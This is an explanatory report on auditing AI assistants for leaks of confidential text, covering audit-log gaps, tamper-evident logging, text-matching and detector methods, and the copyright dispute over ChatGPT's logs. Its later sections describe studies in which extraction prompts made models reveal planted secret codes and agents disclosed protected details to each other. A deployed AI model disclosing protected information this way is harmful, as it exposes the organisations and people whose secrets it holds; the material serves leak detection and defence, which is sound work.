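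A whole product can also be missing from an organisation's records. In March 2026 Anthropic warned that its agent product Cowork did not appear in audit logs, the Compliance API or data exports, and that conversation history was stored on users' own computers. If information leaked through Cowork that month, the only transcript may be on the employee's laptop. By August, customers could retrieve Cowork sessions through the Compliance API, according to Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code*. The coverage still left out Claude Code on the web and sessions run through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services.

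OpenAI's browser, Atlas, had a similar gap in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas for Enterprise*, Atlas sent nothing to the company's compliance interface or to customers' eDiscovery tools. OpenAI advised against using it with confidential data, but it was on by default for ChatGPT Business customers. An investigator therefore needs to know which AI products employees could use on the day of the leak and which of those the organisation was recording.

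### Records held by someone else

When an employee uses an outside provider's assistant, the employer's records cover what the employee sent and what came back, but not what happens to the text on the provider's servers. If a fault at the provider showed one customer's stored conversation to another, or an intruder copied a database of prompts, the employer's log would look normal, since every prompt came from an authorised employee and every answer went back to that employee. Only the provider's internal records could show that somebody else read the text.

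The employer then depends on the provider to notice the leak, keep the relevant records and report what they contain. The Copilot fault was in the logging and was not a leak from Microsoft's servers, but it shows why this dependence is a weakness. Microsoft knew its customers' logs might be incomplete and decided not to tell them.

Connectors let one company's assistant read files stored with another, which splits the evidence between two providers. Microsoft warns that connectors can take Microsoft 365 data out of a customer's environment for processing in external systems. The warning comes from a paper comparing Copilot with its competitors, so Microsoft has an interest in it, but the evidence is split whether or not Microsoft is right about safety. An investigator needs records from both providers, because the company that stores the file may have a record that the connector fetched it,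 while the assistant's provider has the question and the answer.

Personal accounts are harder to audit because the employer is not the customer. OpenAI gives organisations logs from their own ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu workspace, and Anthropic offers its Compliance API to Claude Enterprise and Claude Platform customers. Neither arrangement gives an employer access to conversations in an employee's personal account.

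Suppose a board member pastes the Leeds memo into a personal chatbot account to shorten it. The board member makes the first improper disclosure by giving the memo to an outside company. The chatbot may then disclose it further, for example by bringing up the closure from memory when a relative uses the same account. An audit of the company's own assistant could correctly find that it never revealed the memo and still miss how the news got out.

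A company can get a partial record of an employee's AI use from its own computers. With the right policies, Microsoft's tools can record that an employee visited an AI website and, in the Edge browser, what the employee typed there. For AI apps that the company does not manage, Microsoft records only text prompts, not responses. One of its ready-made policies for detecting sensitive data sent to AI services over the network captures no text unless an administrator changes a setting. If the employee used a private phone, the company would have none of these records and would need the employee or the provider to produce the conversation.

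### Records altered later

An administrator who wants to hide a leak, or an intruder with an administrator's rights, may edit or delete log entries. A *hash chain* makes such changes detectable by using a hash function, which calculates a fingerprint that changes with any edit.

The logging software calculates the first fingerprint from the first entry. It calculates the second from the second entry together with the first fingerprint, and carries on in this way. If *e*ₙ is entry number *n*, *h*ₙ is its fingerprint and H is the hash function, then

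*h*ₙ = H(*h*ₙ₋₁, *e*ₙ).

Each fingerprint therefore depends on every earlier entry. Suppose an administrator edits the second entry below to name the harmless relocation policy instead of the board memo. An investigator then recalculates the fingerprints from the first entry onward and compares them with the stored ones. The fingerprints shown are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Original entry | Stored fingerprint | Recalculated after the edit |
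|---|---|---|
| 1. Marsh signs in | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 2. Assistant reads Board-memo.docx for Marsh | b380 | 19fa |
| 3. Assistant sends response 5102 to Marsh | 52d6 | e04b |

The first mismatch is at entry 2, so the investigator knows where the alteration begins. The third fingerprint also differs, although nobody changed entry 3, because it is calculated partly from the second fingerprint. Deleting entry 2 would also cause a mismatch. The investigator cannot recover the original wording from the chain, so the organisation needs a separate copy of the log.

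An administrator who controls the whole log could edit entry 2 and recalculate every later fingerprint, which would make the chain consistent again. To make such a change detectable, the organisation regularly sends the latest fingerprint to a system the administrator cannot change, such as an outside auditor's. If the auditor received 52d6 after entry 3, an investigator can later recalculate the fingerprints of the first three entries and check that the result is still 52d6, and not the e04b that the altered log would produce.

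The saved copy also exposes an administrator who deletes entries from the end of the log, even though the remaining chain is intact. It does not protect entries written since the last fingerprint was saved. If the organisation sends a fingerprint every hour, an administrator has up to an hour to rewrite recent entries undetected.

An *append-only* log lets people add entries but not change or remove them. The storage system can enforce this by blocking attempts to overwrite or delete an entry before a set date. This prevents tampering only as long as nobody can override the storage system, so it helps to combine it with the saved fingerprints, which an outsider can use to check that the current log still begins with the same entries as before.

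Organisations sometimes have good reason to delete the text of a conversation, for example to stop leaked material spreading. They can do so without breaking the chain if the log contains only a fingerprint of each answer and the text is stored separately. If a copy of a deleted answer turns up later, an investigator can check whether it matches the fingerprint. But someone who reads the log could guess a short answer and check the guess in the same way. The software can prevent this by adding a long random value to each answer before calculating the fingerprint, and storing that value with the text.

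None of this helps with an entry that the software never wrote, because the fingerprints cover only what reaches the log. If the assistant reads the board memo but sends no record of it, the software links the next entry to the previous one, and every later check succeeds. Numbering the entries does not help if the log assigns the numbers on arrival, because the missing event never gets a number. In the Copilot fault, a hash chain would have preserved a record without the file's name. The chain would also have stayed valid if somebody had switched off an agent's conversation log, since stopping a log does not alter its past entries.

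To find a missing entry, the investigator needs a second record made independently of the audit log. Comparing the responses stored in users' mailboxes with the response identifiers in the log would reveal a conversation that has no audit entry, but not an entry that lacks a file name. For that, the storage system would need to keep its own list of the files it supplied to the assistant, which the investigator could compare with the assistant's log to find missing reads.

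## Can a leak be found by comparing stored answers with the protected text?

A company that has both the Leeds memo and the assistant's stored answers can use software to search the answers for the memo's words, even across millions of conversations. This reliably finds copied passages, but it works much less well when the assistant gives the same fact in new words, as assistants often do.

To compare the methods, suppose the memo contains the sentence "The board has agreed to close the Leeds office at the end of March." The table shows how closely four possible answers match it. Marsh received the second answer. The third only implies the closure, and the fourth is a harmless reply to a question about parking.

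| Answer | Longest shared run | Shared three-word sequences (of 12) | Longest common subsequence (of 14 words) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Take a short lease, as the board has agreed to close the Leeds office in March." | 9 words | 7 | 10 |
| "Take a short lease, because the Leeds office closes in March." | 3 words | 1 | 4 |
| "Take a lease that ends in March." | 1 word | 0 | 1 |
| "The Leeds office car park is free until the end of March." | 4 words | 3 | 7 |

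### Exact strings and word sequences

An exact search looks for a passage character by character. If the investigator searches for the whole memo sentence, none of the four answers will match, because even the copied one ends differently. The software should first convert both texts to lower case and remove punctuation and line breaks, or a single changed comma could make the search miss a copy.

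A shorter search term matches more answers, including harmless ones. "Leeds office" appears in three of the answers, but one is the reply about parking, and a company with an office in Leeds will have many more like it. Exact search works best for strings with no innocent use, such as an account number or the code name of a secret project.

Comparing overlapping word sequences, called n-grams, can detect partial copying. The software lists every run of three words in the memo sentence ("the board has", "board has agreed" and so on), which gives 12 sequences, and counts how many appear in the answer. The copied answer contains seven, or 58%. Marsh's answer contains only "the Leeds office", or 8%, while the parking answer contains three, or 25%. A threshold low enough to catch the real leak in Marsh's answer would also flag the parking answer.

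The percentage also depends on what the software divides by. *Containment* is the share of the protected text's sequences that appear in the answer, so it is low when only one sentence leaks from a twenty-page memo. *Jaccard similarity* divides the number of shared sequences by the number of different sequences in the two texts combined, so it falls when an assistant surrounds one leaked sentence with a page of housing advice. An investigator can avoid both problems by comparing the texts sentence by sentence.

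### Fingerprints and Bloom filters

Storing every word sequence from thousands of documents for comparison takes a lot of space. A *document fingerprint* is a smaller set of numbers calculated from the text. The software uses a hash function to turn each sequence of, say, five words into a number, then keeps only some of the numbers.

Winnowing, a common method, keeps the smallest number from every four neighbouring five-word sequences. Any two texts that share eight words in a row will have at least one of these numbers in common, because those eight words contain four such sequences and the software picks the same smallest number from both texts. Winnowing would find the copied Leeds answer, which shares nine words in a row with the memo. It would miss Marsh's answer and the implied one, and would correctly not flag the one about parking.

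The person running the search can use fingerprints of the memo instead of the memo itself, which helps if that person is not allowed to read board papers. Like fingerprints in a log, these still need protection against guessing.

A *Bloom filter* is even more compact. It is a row of positions that all start off. To store a word sequence, the software applies several hash functions, each of which turns the sequence into a position number, and switches those positions on. To look up a sequence, it applies the same functions and checks whether those positions are all on. If any is off, the software never stored that sequence.

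The filter in the example below has 20 positions and two hash functions, and stores three sequences from the memo. The position numbers are invented.

| Step | Sequence | Positions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store | close the Leeds | 4, 17 | Both switched on |
| Store | the Leeds office | 9, 13 | Both switched on |
| Store | end of March | 2, 9 | 2 switched on, 9 already on |
| Look up | the Leeds office | 9, 13 | Both on: a true match |
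| Look up | short lease because | 6, 13 | 6 is off: not stored |
| Look up | free until the | 4, 13 | Both on: a false match |

The last sequence comes from the parking answer and isn't in the memo. It matches because two other sequences happened to switch on its positions. If a filter has *m* positions and *k* hash functions and stores *n* sequences, the chance that a new sequence matches falsely is about

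*p* = (1 − e^(−*kn*/*m*))^*k*.

With *m* = 20, *k* = 2 and *n* = 3, this is (1 − e^(−0.3))², or about 7%.

A real filter would be much larger. With 20 positions for each stored sequence and 14 hash functions, the chance of a false match for each sequence checked falls to about 0.007%, and a million sequences fit into 2.5 megabytes. But a 200-word answer contains 198 three-word sequences, so about one harmless answer in 75 would still match at least once, or about 265,000 in 20 million. An investigator would therefore require several matches in a row, or use the filter only to choose answers for comparison with the full text. That comparison is needed anyway, because a simple Bloom filter cannot show which document a match came from.

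A Bloom filter never misses a sequence it has stored. For the Leeds answers, it would find everything the three-word comparison finds but be no better at detecting a paraphrase.

### Word order and meaning

The *longest common subsequence* of two texts is the longest list of words that appears in both in the same order, even if other words come between them. Researchers often report it as a score called ROUGE-L. Small edits affect it less than they affect matches between word sequences. If the copied answer had said that the board "has now formally agreed to close" the office, the added words would have broken up some of the three-word sequences but left the subsequence at 10 words out of 14.

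Marsh's answer shares only four words with the memo, "the Leeds office March". The parking answer shares seven, so the harmless answer again scores higher than the leak. The method is also slow. Comparing a 500-word memo with a 200-word answer takes about 100,000 steps, so comparing it with 20 million such answers takes about 2 trillion. It makes sense to use a faster method first to find the answers most likely to contain a leak.

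*Embedding similarity* is the only one of these methods designed to compare meaning. An embedding model turns each passage into a long list of numbers, and is trained to produce similar lists for passages with similar meanings. The software then treats two lists as vectors and measures the angle between them, usually with cosine similarity, which is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and close to 0 if the passages have little in common.

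Marsh's answer should score well here because it means much the same as the memo. But "The Leeds office will stay open after March" would probably score well too, since it is about the same subject. The answer that only recommends a lease ending in March might score poorly because it doesn't mention the office. As with containment, comparing single sentences is better because a page of general advice can dilute the score. The investigator still has to choose a threshold, and then a person or a detector that judges meaning has to check the answers that score above it.

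### The dispute over ChatGPT's logs

The largest public test of text matching comes from copyright suits against OpenAI. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and that a dozen similar cases went to Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan in April 2025. The publishers say, among other things, that ChatGPT "regurgitates" their articles, reproducing them word for word or nearly so. News articles are not secret, but as in the Leeds case, somebody has to search stored answers for text that should not be there.

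The first dispute was over whether OpenAI had to keep the answers. In May 2025 the court ordered it to preserve all potentially relevant output, including temporary chats and API responses, which OpenAI had previously kept for 30 days, according to Willison's *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats*. OpenAI said it would appeal. Law360 reported that in June the publishers urged the judge to keep the order in force, arguing that OpenAI would otherwise delete more evidence. In *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, OpenAI says it later restored users' control over their deleted chats.

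The next dispute was over how many conversations the publishers could see. OpenAI says the Times first demanded 1.4 billion. The publishers asked for a sample of 120 million, and OpenAI negotiated this down to 20 million, according to a Ukrainian news report by Сизов (2026), *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT*.

OpenAI then objected to handing over even the 20 million conversations, and offered to search them itself and produce only those that involved the publishers' work. In November 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who handles the exchange of evidence, ordered it to produce the whole sample. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025) reports that, in Wang's view, OpenAI had not explained how users' privacy was at risk when a protective order already covered the data. OpenAI (2025) filed objections, but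 Judge Stein upheld the decision, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*.

OpenAI had also argued that 99.99% of the conversations were irrelevant. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Ordered to Hand Over 20M ChatGPT Logs*, Wang replied that the sample was a small part of the "tens of billions" of consumer conversations OpenAI keeps, and that it was relevant to the alleged copying, to damages and to OpenAI's defence. If the decision had let OpenAI choose the conversations, the publishers would have seen only those that matched OpenAI's search terms, and could not have checked what the terms missed.

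Before handing over the sample, OpenAI removed or masked personal details and other private information. It also limited the publishers' ability to copy and print the data. The publishers complain that so many redactions made the sample "unusable". It is safer to treat this word as the publishers' allegation, although Сизов attributes it to the court.

In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, from before the company introduced a filter to block regurgitation. These older logs matter because a sample collected after that would show only the regurgitation that the filter missed. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that Wang postponed a decision on an earlier request for sanctions against OpenAI.

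### What the searches found

On 4 September 2026 both sides asked Judge Stein to decide central parts of the case without a trial. OpenAI's *Defendants’ Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) states that the company's expert searched the 20 million conversations for the publishers' articles and found 24 cases of verbatim regurgitation. OpenAI repeated this figure in a brief of 23 October, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026).

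The September brief also gives rates from the publishers' own experts. The table converts them into cases per million conversations.

| Search | Rate in OpenAI's brief | Per million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's expert, all publishers | 0.00012% | 1.2 |
| The Times and the Daily News group | 0.00011% | 1.1 |
| Ziff Davis, owner of CNET and PCMag | 0.00002% | 0.2 |
| Center for Investigative Reporting | 0.000008% | 0.08 |
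| The Intercept | 0.000002% | 0.02 |

The longest verbatim passages were 29 and 43 words. In the related case about books, OpenAI puts the rate at no more than 0.00007% of conversations (0.7 per million) and the typical passage at a few dozen words, according to MLex's *OpenAI moves for judgment against authors’ US copyright claims* (2026).

The publishers' rates cannot all come from the sample of 20 million conversations, because 0.000002% of 20 million is less than half a conversation. The likely explanation is that some come from a larger set. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that the two sides' opening expert reports contained 68 alleged regurgitations from 108 million conversations, presumably the 20 million plus the later 88 million. Two cases in 108 million would match The Intercept's rate. That rate is also lower partly because it covers only one publisher's articles.

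The two totals are still hard to reconcile. If the 68 cases include all 24 that OpenAI's expert found, the other 88 million conversations contained only 44, or 0.5 per million. That is less than half the rate in the smaller sample, even though the 88 million come from before the filter. The experts may have used different rules for what counted as a match, or searched one set more thoroughly than the other.

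These figures for the publishers' searches come from OpenAI's description of them. The publishers' own brief is heavily redacted, and in it they don't ask for a ruling against OpenAI over ChatGPT's answers. They say that question must wait until the court decides whether to penalise OpenAI over the evidence. So there is no full public account of the log searches from the publishers themselves.

Both sides also tested whether they could make the models reproduce articles. OpenAI's expert asked the models about 710 randomly chosen articles and found no regurgitated text in more than 68,000 outputs. In a second test, the expert used more than 9,400 prompts designed to extract text from 19 articles and recovered 2.3% of their content on average. The publishers' experts used more than 250 million prompts, some of them on non-public models. By OpenAI's account, they extracted parts of fewer than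 2.6% of the articles at issue, and on average less than 4.4% of each of those articles' text.

Tests like these measure what a model can reproduce when someone deliberately tries to extract text. They don't show what it told real users, so they cannot replace a search of the logs. A log search covers only what users happened to ask, so it doesn't show what else the model could reproduce.

### The sanctions motion

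On 9 July 2026 the publishers asked the court to penalise OpenAI for hiding and destroying evidence. They allege that OpenAI claimed for two years that it could not search its training data and logs for their articles, although it already had tools to do so. They base this on sworn testimony that an OpenAI engineer, Vinnie Monaco, gave in April. Wang had ordered that session after finding Monaco badly prepared for an earlier one, according to the Daily Herald's *Chicago Tribune seeks ‘serious sanctions’ against OpenAI*. The public version of the motion blacks out what Monaco admitted.

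Сизов reports allegations that, by the time the Times sued, OpenAI had collected about 78 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations and used them to measure how much ChatGPT reproduced other authors' work. Shortly after the suit began, OpenAI allegedly added a Bloom filter to a set of tools called Project Giraffe to detect and record regurgitation in ChatGPT's output. The Daily Herald describes Project Giraffe as an internal operation whose stated purpose was to limit such copying.

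If the allegation is true, OpenAI was already running the kind of search that the publishers wanted. A Bloom filter is fast enough to check answers as the model produces them, and a record of its matches would be a useful list of conversations to examine. The list would omit any copying of text that OpenAI had not loaded into the filter, and it could include false matches. The public reports do not give the filter's size, its contents or the length of the sequences it stored, so nobody outside the case can estimate how much copying the list would omit or how many of its matches would be false.

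The publishers also allege that OpenAI deleted billions of ChatGPT responses in violation of the preservation order, and that it replaced millions of conversations in the sample they had requested. They want the court to stop OpenAI from using the 20 million conversations as evidence because, they say, the sample is unreliable. They also want the court to treat it as established that the logs would have shown substantial regurgitation, to tell the jury about the deletions, and to make OpenAI pay their costs. *New York Times and other publishers ask court to penalize OpenAI* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), first published in the Times, quotes the Times's lead lawyer as saying that OpenAI "lied to the Times, the Daily News plaintiffs, the public and the court".

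OpenAI denies this. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, called the accusations "blatantly false" and said the Times was trying to invade the privacy of people not involved in the case (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI in high-stakes AI copyright fight*). OpenAI answered an earlier accusation in more detail. In 2024 the Times said OpenAI had destroyed data on a machine it had provided for the publishers' searches. OpenAI replied that a change the Times requested had wiped the folder structure on a temporary drive, that no actual data was lost, and that the Times only had to rerun its searches.

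The motion was still pending on 4 September 2026, and there seems to be no report of a ruling since. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Judge Stein had not decided the main copyright questions by early November either. The allegations about deleted and replaced logs therefore remain unproven, as does OpenAI's claim that its sample is representative.

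### What 24 in 20 million can show

If the sample was random and the search found every verbatim copy, the estimated rate is 24 in 20 million conversations, or 1.2 per million. Another random sample would probably give a slightly different count. The Poisson distribution describes this variation for rare, independent events. For a count of 24, it gives a 95% interval of about 15.4 to 35.7 cases per 20 million conversations, or 0.8 to 1.8 per million.

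Cutting the sample from 120 million conversations to 20 million made this estimate less precise, but not drastically. At the same rate, the larger sample would have contained about 144 cases, with an interval of about 1.0 to 1.4 per million. The cut probably mattered more for small publishers such as The Intercept, whose articles appear so rarely that 20 million conversations could easily contain no cases.

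A low rate can still mean many cases. OpenAI keeps tens of billions of conversations. At 1.2 cases of verbatim copying per million, every 10 billion conversations would contain about 12,000 cases (interval roughly 8,000 to 18,000).

The interval accounts for sampling error but not for copies that the search missed. If the search found half of all copies, the true rate would be 2.4 per million, which is outside the interval. If it found a tenth, the rate would be 12 per million.

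A search can miss copies that are shorter than its minimum match length. OpenAI's description of its expert's search doesn't give this minimum, though it must have been short enough to include the 29-word passage. The publishers stated thresholds for a different comparison, between their articles and OpenAI's training copies. According to PPC Land, the Times and the Daily News group asked for a ruling only on articles where 80% of the three-word sequences appeared in OpenAI's copy and the two texts shared 16 words in a row. Ziff Davis required either 95% containment, or 80% containment and a Jaccard similarity above 50% for single words.

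Those rules are sensible for showing that somebody copied a whole article. An investigator who used the first rule in the Leeds case would miss even an exact copy of the memo's sentence, because it is only 14 words long. With a lower minimum, the investigator would find more copies, but also more chance matches, such as common phrases and quotations that appeared in many newspapers.

Masking personal details can also hide copies of text that contains names, as news articles often do. Suppose the masking software replaces "Leeds" with a placeholder in the copied answer. The longest run of words that the answer shares with the memo falls from nine to seven, and the fingerprint method described above might then miss the copy. An investigator can reduce the problem by running the same software on the protected text before comparing the two, but this works only if the software masks the same words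 both times.

The choice of sample could matter even more. Because copying is so rare, removing a tiny number of conversations that contain it would distort the rate, whereas deleting or replacing conversations without regard to their content would hardly change it. Suppose a sample originally contained 264 cases of copying and somebody removed 240 of them. More than 99.99% of the conversations would remain, but the rate would fall to an eleventh of its true value. No public evidence shows that OpenAI did this, but the possibility explains why the publishers dispute how OpenAI assembled the sample as well as the count. Chats that expired under the 30-day rule before the court's order could also be missing from the sample, and they may have differed from the chats that users kept.

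The search also did not count paraphrases. This is defensible in a copyright case, because copyright protects an author's wording and not the facts. OpenAI makes this point in its brief, arguing that "Nobody owns facts". In a confidentiality case the fact itself needs protecting, so a count of 24 verbatim copies in 20 million conversations is almost no help in estimating how often an assistant would reveal a secret such as the Leeds closure.

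Assistants that retrieve documents may be especially hard to audit by matching text. OpenAI says that when ChatGPT browses the web, it limits how many words from any one source can appear in its answer. Willison notes that Anthropic's instructions for Claude's search tool likewise tell Claude to quote no more than a short sentence. Under such limits, an assistant will usually restate what it has read. If a company gives its own assistant a similar instruction, a search for the memo's wording will find fewer leaks even if the assistant reveals just as many facts.

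Finally, the rate depends on which conversations it includes. Most ChatGPT users are not asking about old newspaper articles. If 99.99% of the sample was irrelevant, as OpenAI argued, about 2,000 conversations were relevant. If all 24 cases were among them, the rate in those conversations was about 1.2%. This is only a rough illustration, because the 99.99% figure was an argument in a court dispute and probably not a careful measurement. But an organisation could make its own assistant look safe in the same way, by counting thousands of questions unrelated to the protected text, such as ones about holiday forms.

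A company investigating the Leeds memo would do better to check only the conversations in which the assistant opened the memo. If the audit log is complete, the company can use it to find these conversations before comparing any text. In the Leeds case, the log identified only one. With so few answers, the company can set a very low threshold for a match and accept the false matches, or have somebody read every answer in full.

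## How well do classifiers and model judges recognise a disclosure?

Anyone who compared Marsh's answer with the board memo would see that the answer reveals the closure, although the two texts share no more than three consecutive words. No organisation can have people check a million answers this way, so it needs software that recognises sensitive content by its form or meaning. Detectors range from simple pattern searches to language models acting as judges. They do much better when they can compare an answer with the secret, but when disclosures are rare, even a good detector produces mostly false alarms.

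### Patterns, entities and trained classifiers

A pattern detector looks for text with a known form, such as the nine digits of a US Social Security number. It may also use a checksum. Card issuers, for example, calculate the last digit of a card number from the others, so nine in ten random numbers of the right length fail the check. An entity detector uses a small trained model to mark the names of people, places and organisations.

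*Anonymous-by-Construction* (2026) describes how two widely used tools combine these methods. Presidio, a free toolkit from Microsoft, uses patterns, entity recognition and nearby words, such as "card" beside a long number. Google's Data Loss Prevention service uses patterns, checksums, trained detectors and rules about nearby words.

Neither tool's output depends on who is asking. *Towards Contextual Sensitive Data Detection* (2025) points out that they treat any match with a known pattern as sensitive, whatever the context. In Marsh's answer they could at most mark "Leeds" as a place and "March" as a date, and they would do the same with the harmless answer about parking.

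A trained classifier learns from labelled examples instead of following fixed rules. It suits recurring content, such as medical details or passwords, because an organisation can collect thousands of examples. An organisation won't have that many examples of people revealing one particular secret, such as the Leeds closure.

No one seems to have published a test of a commercial data-loss product on a workplace assistant's answers. *SurrogateShield* (2026) suggests one reason is that vendors do not fully reveal how their products detect personal data. This makes a controlled comparison difficult, so researchers tend to test Presidio instead. Most of the evidence therefore comes from other kinds of text.

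*Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) compared four tools on 1,773 scanned documents that people had checked by hand. Presidio found 97% of the documents with a Social Security number, Google's service 93%, Amazon Comprehend 77% and Microsoft Azure's language service 70%. The researchers had recorded eleven kinds of sensitive information, seven of which no tool could detect. The tools also couldn't tell a home address from an employer's.

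Detection is much worse when personal data is not in its standard form. In the multilingual benchmark *REDACT* (2026), Presidio found 2% of partial mentions and 7% of obfuscated ones. Presidio also found 7% of the most sensitive items, compared with 74% for GPT-4.1 and 77% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. An assistant that rewords what it has read will often produce the kind of mention Presidio misses.

Pattern tools can also flag far too much. *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026) measured Presidio's recall at 75% on maths tutoring transcripts but its precision at only 25%, because it mistook mathematical notation for personal data. Several language models had similar recall with far fewer false alarms. *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models* (2026) reports that Presidio handled email addresses perfectly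 but had precision and recall between 52% and 62% for locations. An investigator therefore needs a tool's score for the kind of data that may have leaked, as a single overall score is of little use.

*Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (2026) comes closest to the conditions of an audit. The researchers adjusted each detector until it wrongly flagged a type of personal data in only 0.1% of 100,000 real chatbot conversations, then compared recall on standard benchmarks. The classifier they trained had the highest recall in 11 of 14 comparisons using their own labels, and in 9 using the benchmarks' original labels. They also used their own labels to count the false alarms, so the test may favour their classifier. Limiting false alarms on ordinary conversations before measuring recall is still a sensible approach.

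### What changes when the detector knows the secret

Feng and Stiller ran secret-aware and secret-blind judges on the same material. They had trained open models on invented 16-character codes and used prompts meant to extract those codes to collect 26,854 answers from ten model versions. They counted 6,426 answers (24%) as leaks because they contained the whole code after removing spaces and punctuation, or after decoding once from base64, a common way of writing data as text.

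| Judge | Has the code? | What it flags |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Yes | The code exactly as written |
| Normalised match | Yes | The code after a clean-up of the text |
| Reconstruction | Yes | The code after removing separators or decoding base64 |
| Keyword rule | No | A word such as "code" or "password", together with a long run of letters or digits or a similar sign |
| Llama-Guard-3-8B, a safety classifier | No | Any answer it labels "unsafe" |
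| Qwen3-32B, a model judge | No | An answer that it thinks reveals or encodes the requested code |

Feng and Stiller publish the results for these six judges as a chart, without a table of recall and precision. For each model version, the chart shows the number of answers a judge flagged divided by the number of real leaks. This ratio can be misleading, because a judge that missed 100 of 200 leaks and wrongly flagged 100 other answers would score a perfect 1.

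Some of the results follow from the definitions. The reconstruction judge agrees completely with the researchers' standard because it applies the same rule. Exact matching cannot produce a false positive, because any answer containing the code also meets the standard. However, it misses codes that a model has spaced out or encoded.

The secret-blind judges can make both kinds of mistake. The keyword rule, as Feng and Stiller describe it, would flag the refusal "I cannot share confidential access codes" because "confidential" is a long enough run of letters. Llama Guard looks for unsafe content in general, so its verdict only roughly indicates whether a code leaked. Qwen3-32B was asked specifically about leaks, but it saw only the first 1,000 characters of each request and answer and could not check whether a code was the real one. A current model might judge better, but it could not check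 this either without the real code.

Another detector was given the format of the codes (16 characters drawn from the digits 2 to 9 and the capital letters except I and O) but not their values. It flagged 11,400 answers, of which 6,426 were real leaks, a precision of 56%. Precision ranged from 45% to 82% across model versions. Recall was 100%, but only because every real code has this format.

The other 4,974 flagged answers contained a string of the right form with the wrong value. They make up 24% of the answers that did not leak the code. The rate is high because the prompts asked for codes, and a model can respond by making one up. Ordinary office conversations contain few strings like this, so the same detector would raise fewer false alarms there.

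An organisation could remove almost all of these false alarms by giving the detector a hash of each code. The detector would hash every 16-character string it found and compare the result with the hashes it was given, so the person running it would not need to see the codes. Guessing a code from its hash would be impractical, because this format allows about 10²⁴ codes.

A hash does not help with the Leeds closure, because people can word it in many ways. The organisation has to give a model judge the fact in plain words, such as "The Leeds office will close in March." The judge's instructions and logs then contain the secret too, and if an outside company runs the model, that company also receives it.

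Even a judge that has been given the secret cannot determine from the answer alone where the information came from. Suppose Marsh had written, "I hear Leeds is closing in March. Should I renew?" and the assistant had repeated the rumour. The judge would flag the reply, although Marsh had supplied the information. Feng and Stiller excluded 6,344 answers obtained with one attack method for a similar reason: the attack prompts could expose the code. An investigator should therefore give the judge the user's prompt as well, and decide in advance whether confirming a rumour counts as a disclosure.

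### How accurate are judges that look for meaning?

In their benchmark, El Yagoubi and colleagues found many leaks in messages between agents. They also compared detection methods on 1,000 labelled pieces of text from agents' traces.

| Method | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Search for planted markers | 8% | 0% |
| Markers and patterns | 18% | 0.2% |
| Model judge | 92.6% | 6.2% |
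| All methods together | 93.4% | 4.8% |

The judge, a small model (Qwen-2.5-7B), found most of the leaks that the simpler methods missed. One of the false positive rates looks wrong, because the combined system is reported to raise fewer false alarms than the judge alone, which is impossible if it flags everything that any of its parts flags. This is a minor problem because the judge's advantage is so large.

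The judge's instructions reportedly never included the protected values. A judge can recognise disclosures without them in this benchmark because a diagnosis or a salary looks sensitive by itself. The results probably overstate how well a judge would recognise leaked business secrets, since a remark that an office closes in March doesn't look sensitive by itself.

Raising the threshold from 0.72 to 0.85 on a separate set of 200 texts cut the false positive rate from 4.8% to 1.2%, but recall fell from 92.6% to 78.7%.

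Wang and colleagues report better figures for a judge in their tests of agents that pass summaries to one another. The judge labels each output as an exact disclosure, a paraphrase, a hint at the sensitive category, or no disclosure. Two authors checked outputs by hand without knowing which experimental condition each came from. They first labelled 144 outputs from one experiment, some of which the team used to set the judge's threshold before looking at outputs from later experiments. They then checked 50 outputs from each of two models in an experiment where the only protection was a vague warning such as "use discretion". The judge's recall was 0.978 for GPT-5-mini's outputs and 0.949 for DeepSeek-R1-32B's, with precision above 0.97 for both.

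These figures rest on few cases, corresponding to about one missed leak for GPT-5-mini and two for DeepSeek. Leaks were also very common, occurring in 44 of the 48 GPT-5-mini outputs with a vague warning and 38 of the 48 from DeepSeek. A detector that flagged every one of these outputs would have had a precision of 92% and 79%, respectively. The judge's high precision therefore does not show how well it would work in a company where one answer in 10,000 is a disclosure.

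The recall is more impressive. A search of the same outputs for forbidden phrases and their known variants found only 37 of the 44 leaks from GPT-5-mini and 26 of the 38 from DeepSeek.

The judge was less reliable in another experiment, where software had removed the forbidden phrases before the final agent wrote its output. It flagged 31 of 288 outputs for GPT-5-mini and 39 of 288 for DeepSeek, but some of these contained only general language about a sensitive topic. Two people from outside the team checked 130 outputs. They agreed that 10 were leaks and disagreed about 27. Readers would also disagree about whether one of the experiment's outputs was a disclosure. In it, the agent no longer revealed that someone had lost their job, but advised against sharing "employment status or related details".

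Das and colleagues use separate tests for explicit and implicit leaks. In the explicit test, a model judge gets the conversation, the true secret and a few examples, and scores from 1 to 10 how clearly the conversation reveals the secret. A score of 9 or more counts as a leak.

The implicit test measures what a reader could work out. A model that does not know the secret guesses it 20 times from slightly altered versions of the conversation. If one guess makes up a large enough share of the 20 and is correct, the test counts a leak. In symbols, if *H* is the conversation, *s* the secret, *g* the most common guess, *κ* its share of the guesses and *δ* the required share, then the two tests together flag a leak when

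*H* reveals *s*, or *κ* ≥ *δ* and *g* = *s*.

With *δ* = 0.9, at least 18 of the 20 guesses have to agree.

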